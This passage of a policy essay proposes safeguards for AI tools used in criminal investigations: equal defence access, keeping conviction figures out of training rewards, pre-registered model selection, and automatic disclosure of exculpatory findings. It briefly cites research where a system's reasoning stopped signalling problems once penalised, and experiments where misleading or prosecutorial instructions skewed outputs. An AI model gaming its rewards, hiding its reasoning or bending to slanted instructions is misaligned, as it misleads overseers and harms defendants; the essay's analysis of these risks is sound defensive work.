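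*Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* recommends that defendants have equal access to investigative technology, even when the state didn't use it in their case. According to the chapter, some makers of forensic software have refused to train people outside law enforcement and limited which defence experts can buy their products. Contracts could require vendors to offer public defenders products and training on the same terms as the police.

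This still leaves the period before a suspect is charged, when there may be no defence lawyer and camera footage is most likely to disappear. The chapter cites other scholars who have suggested a "defender general", an official who would represent the interests of defendants in general. It suggests that this official could oversee the defence's part in designing and testing software. The same office could run the exculpatory search until a suspect has a lawyer, and then hand over the results. That would cost money in cases that never reach court, and police would worry about leaks from live investigations. Both concerns are reasonable, and limiting the search to serious crimes would reduce them.

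The prosecution's system could still overwhelm the defence with thousands of trivial items or withhold an alibi it found. Examiners could test for withholding by planting exculpatory items where only a search for incriminating evidence is likely to find them.

### Keeping conviction figures away from the rewards

None of these rewards will stay neutral if developers or agencies quietly favour the version of a tool that produces more charges. A stricter arrangement would bar the use of conviction and clearance figures to train or choose a model or to set the vendor's pay, but let auditors see them. The table shows how an agency might divide the available figures.

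| Figure | Use in training | Use in choosing and paying for tools | Show to auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker-side score and Brier score on practice files | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same scores on secret files | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confirmed checks in the search log | Yes, with regular human regrading | Yes | Yes |
| Written reasons for stopping | No | No | Yes |
| Convictions and clearances | No | No | Yes |

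Auditors need the last row because a change in it can reveal a problem that the other scores don't show. If clearances rise after an agency adopts a tool, but more of the resulting cases collapse, someone should read the files. As Goodhart's law implies, the figures are more informative if nobody gains by raising them. Baker and colleagues' experiment supports this, since the system's reasoning remained a useful warning sign until the researchers began to penalise it.

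A vendor could easily evade this arrangement without breaking any obvious rule. It could train 50 versions that do equally well on the official tests and sell the one that led to the most charges in a pilot. Chou and colleagues examined this kind of search, in which someone picks the most convenient of many equally accurate models. They concluded that even an auditor with all the training data and code would find nothing wrong, because the chosen model really does come from that code. An auditor can detect the search only if the developer has registered in advance how it will choose a model. Before a trial of competing products, an agency could likewise publish the tests and the rule for picking the winner.

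Some critics of AI in prosecution would still let case outcomes influence the system's rules. The New Atlantis' *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, a summer 2026 essay co-written by a former prosecutor, sets four conditions. Officials must define the legal terms and rules that the system applies, the same facts must always produce the same output, and prosecutors must be able to reconstruct how the system reached it. The fourth is that officials should revise the rules based partly on case outcomes. Having people make these revisions deliberately is better than automatic retraining on verdicts, but an official who loosens a rule after several acquittals could still introduce a conviction target.

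Outcomes that reveal an error should go to the developers. If DNA evidence clears someone the tool had treated as guilty, for example, they should find out what the tool missed and turn the case into a new test file. An ordinary acquittal or conviction doesn't establish what the right answer was, so it should go only to the auditors.

### Agencies that want convictions

Someone has to require these designs. The United States has no dedicated federal regulation of AI, only a mix of professional guidance, court orders and state rules, according to *United States of America*, the Blavatnik School of Government's entry in an atlas of AI in courts. Pulvino and colleagues suggest using a federal order of July 2025 that requires the AI systems the government buys to be neutral. They think a system that consistently leans towards prosecution might breach it. But the order applies to federal purchases,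 and local offices handle the great majority of American prosecutions. Pulvino and colleagues also want the ABA to consider requiring lawyers to tell the court and the other side when they have used AI.

Jenia Turner, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, goes further in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Turner on AI Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2026). She calls for stricter regulation and for public investment to make AI tools reliable, secure and widely available to both sides. Her survey suggests that prosecutors and defence lawyers use AI cautiously, for tasks where they think the risk is low or human review can reduce it. This is mildly reassuring, though lawyers describing their own habits have reason to sound careful. Turner warns that if a prosecutor relies uncritically on AI to find exculpatory evidence and it misses some, this can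 violate due process and lead to a wrongful conviction.

The British law reform charity JUSTICE (2025) proposes two requirements for AI in the justice system. Each use should aim to improve access to justice, fair and lawful decisions, or openness to scrutiny, so saving detectives' time would not be enough. Everyone involved, from developers to users, should also have a duty to act responsibly, which includes pausing, redesigning or stopping if they identify significant risks to human rights or the rule of law. The framework is not legally binding, and police under pressure may not consider any risk significant enough to act on. Agencies could make the duty firmer by agreeing in advance to suspend a tool if its weaker-side score on secret files falls below a fixed level.

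A sceptic would reply that an agency judged on convictions will undermine the neutrality of a tool whatever its developers intended. Detectives can ignore the list of exculpatory items, or managers can rewrite the instructions. Small changes are enough. In Pulvino and colleagues' experiment, detailed instructions from a prosecutor raised the score for charging by about seven points. Brown and colleagues found that a misleading sentence had about twice as much effect in the standing instructions, or at the end of the material, as in the middle of the record. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* argues that police can also leave the AI step out of their reports, so that the defence never learns how they identified the suspect.

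Technical controls address part of this problem. An outside body could hold the standing instructions and approve any change, and the log could record every search and setting. A court can then order disclosure. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases* includes an American lawsuit over disability benefits in which a court made the state hand over its budgeting tool's methods, training data and weights. But a log is useful only to defendants who know the AI investigator was involved, and most who plead guilty will never ask.

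Automatic disclosure is a better answer. If the tool sends its list of exculpatory items to the defence, or to a defender general when no one has been charged yet, detectives gain nothing by ignoring it. The search also runs in every case, so detectives no longer decide whether to make a search that could lose them a clearance. The list would need protections for witnesses and informants, and a judge could review those protections.

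An agency can still refuse to buy such a tool, and US law gives it a reason to. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) and later decisions, prosecutors must disclose important exculpatory evidence that they or the police know about. A tool that finds more of this evidence gives prosecutors more to disclose, while an agency that searches only for incriminating evidence can truthfully say it knew of no exculpatory evidence. No scoring rule can solve this problem, but legislators could, by allowing agencies to use AI to search for incriminating evidence only if they search the same material equally thoroughly for exculpatory evidence.
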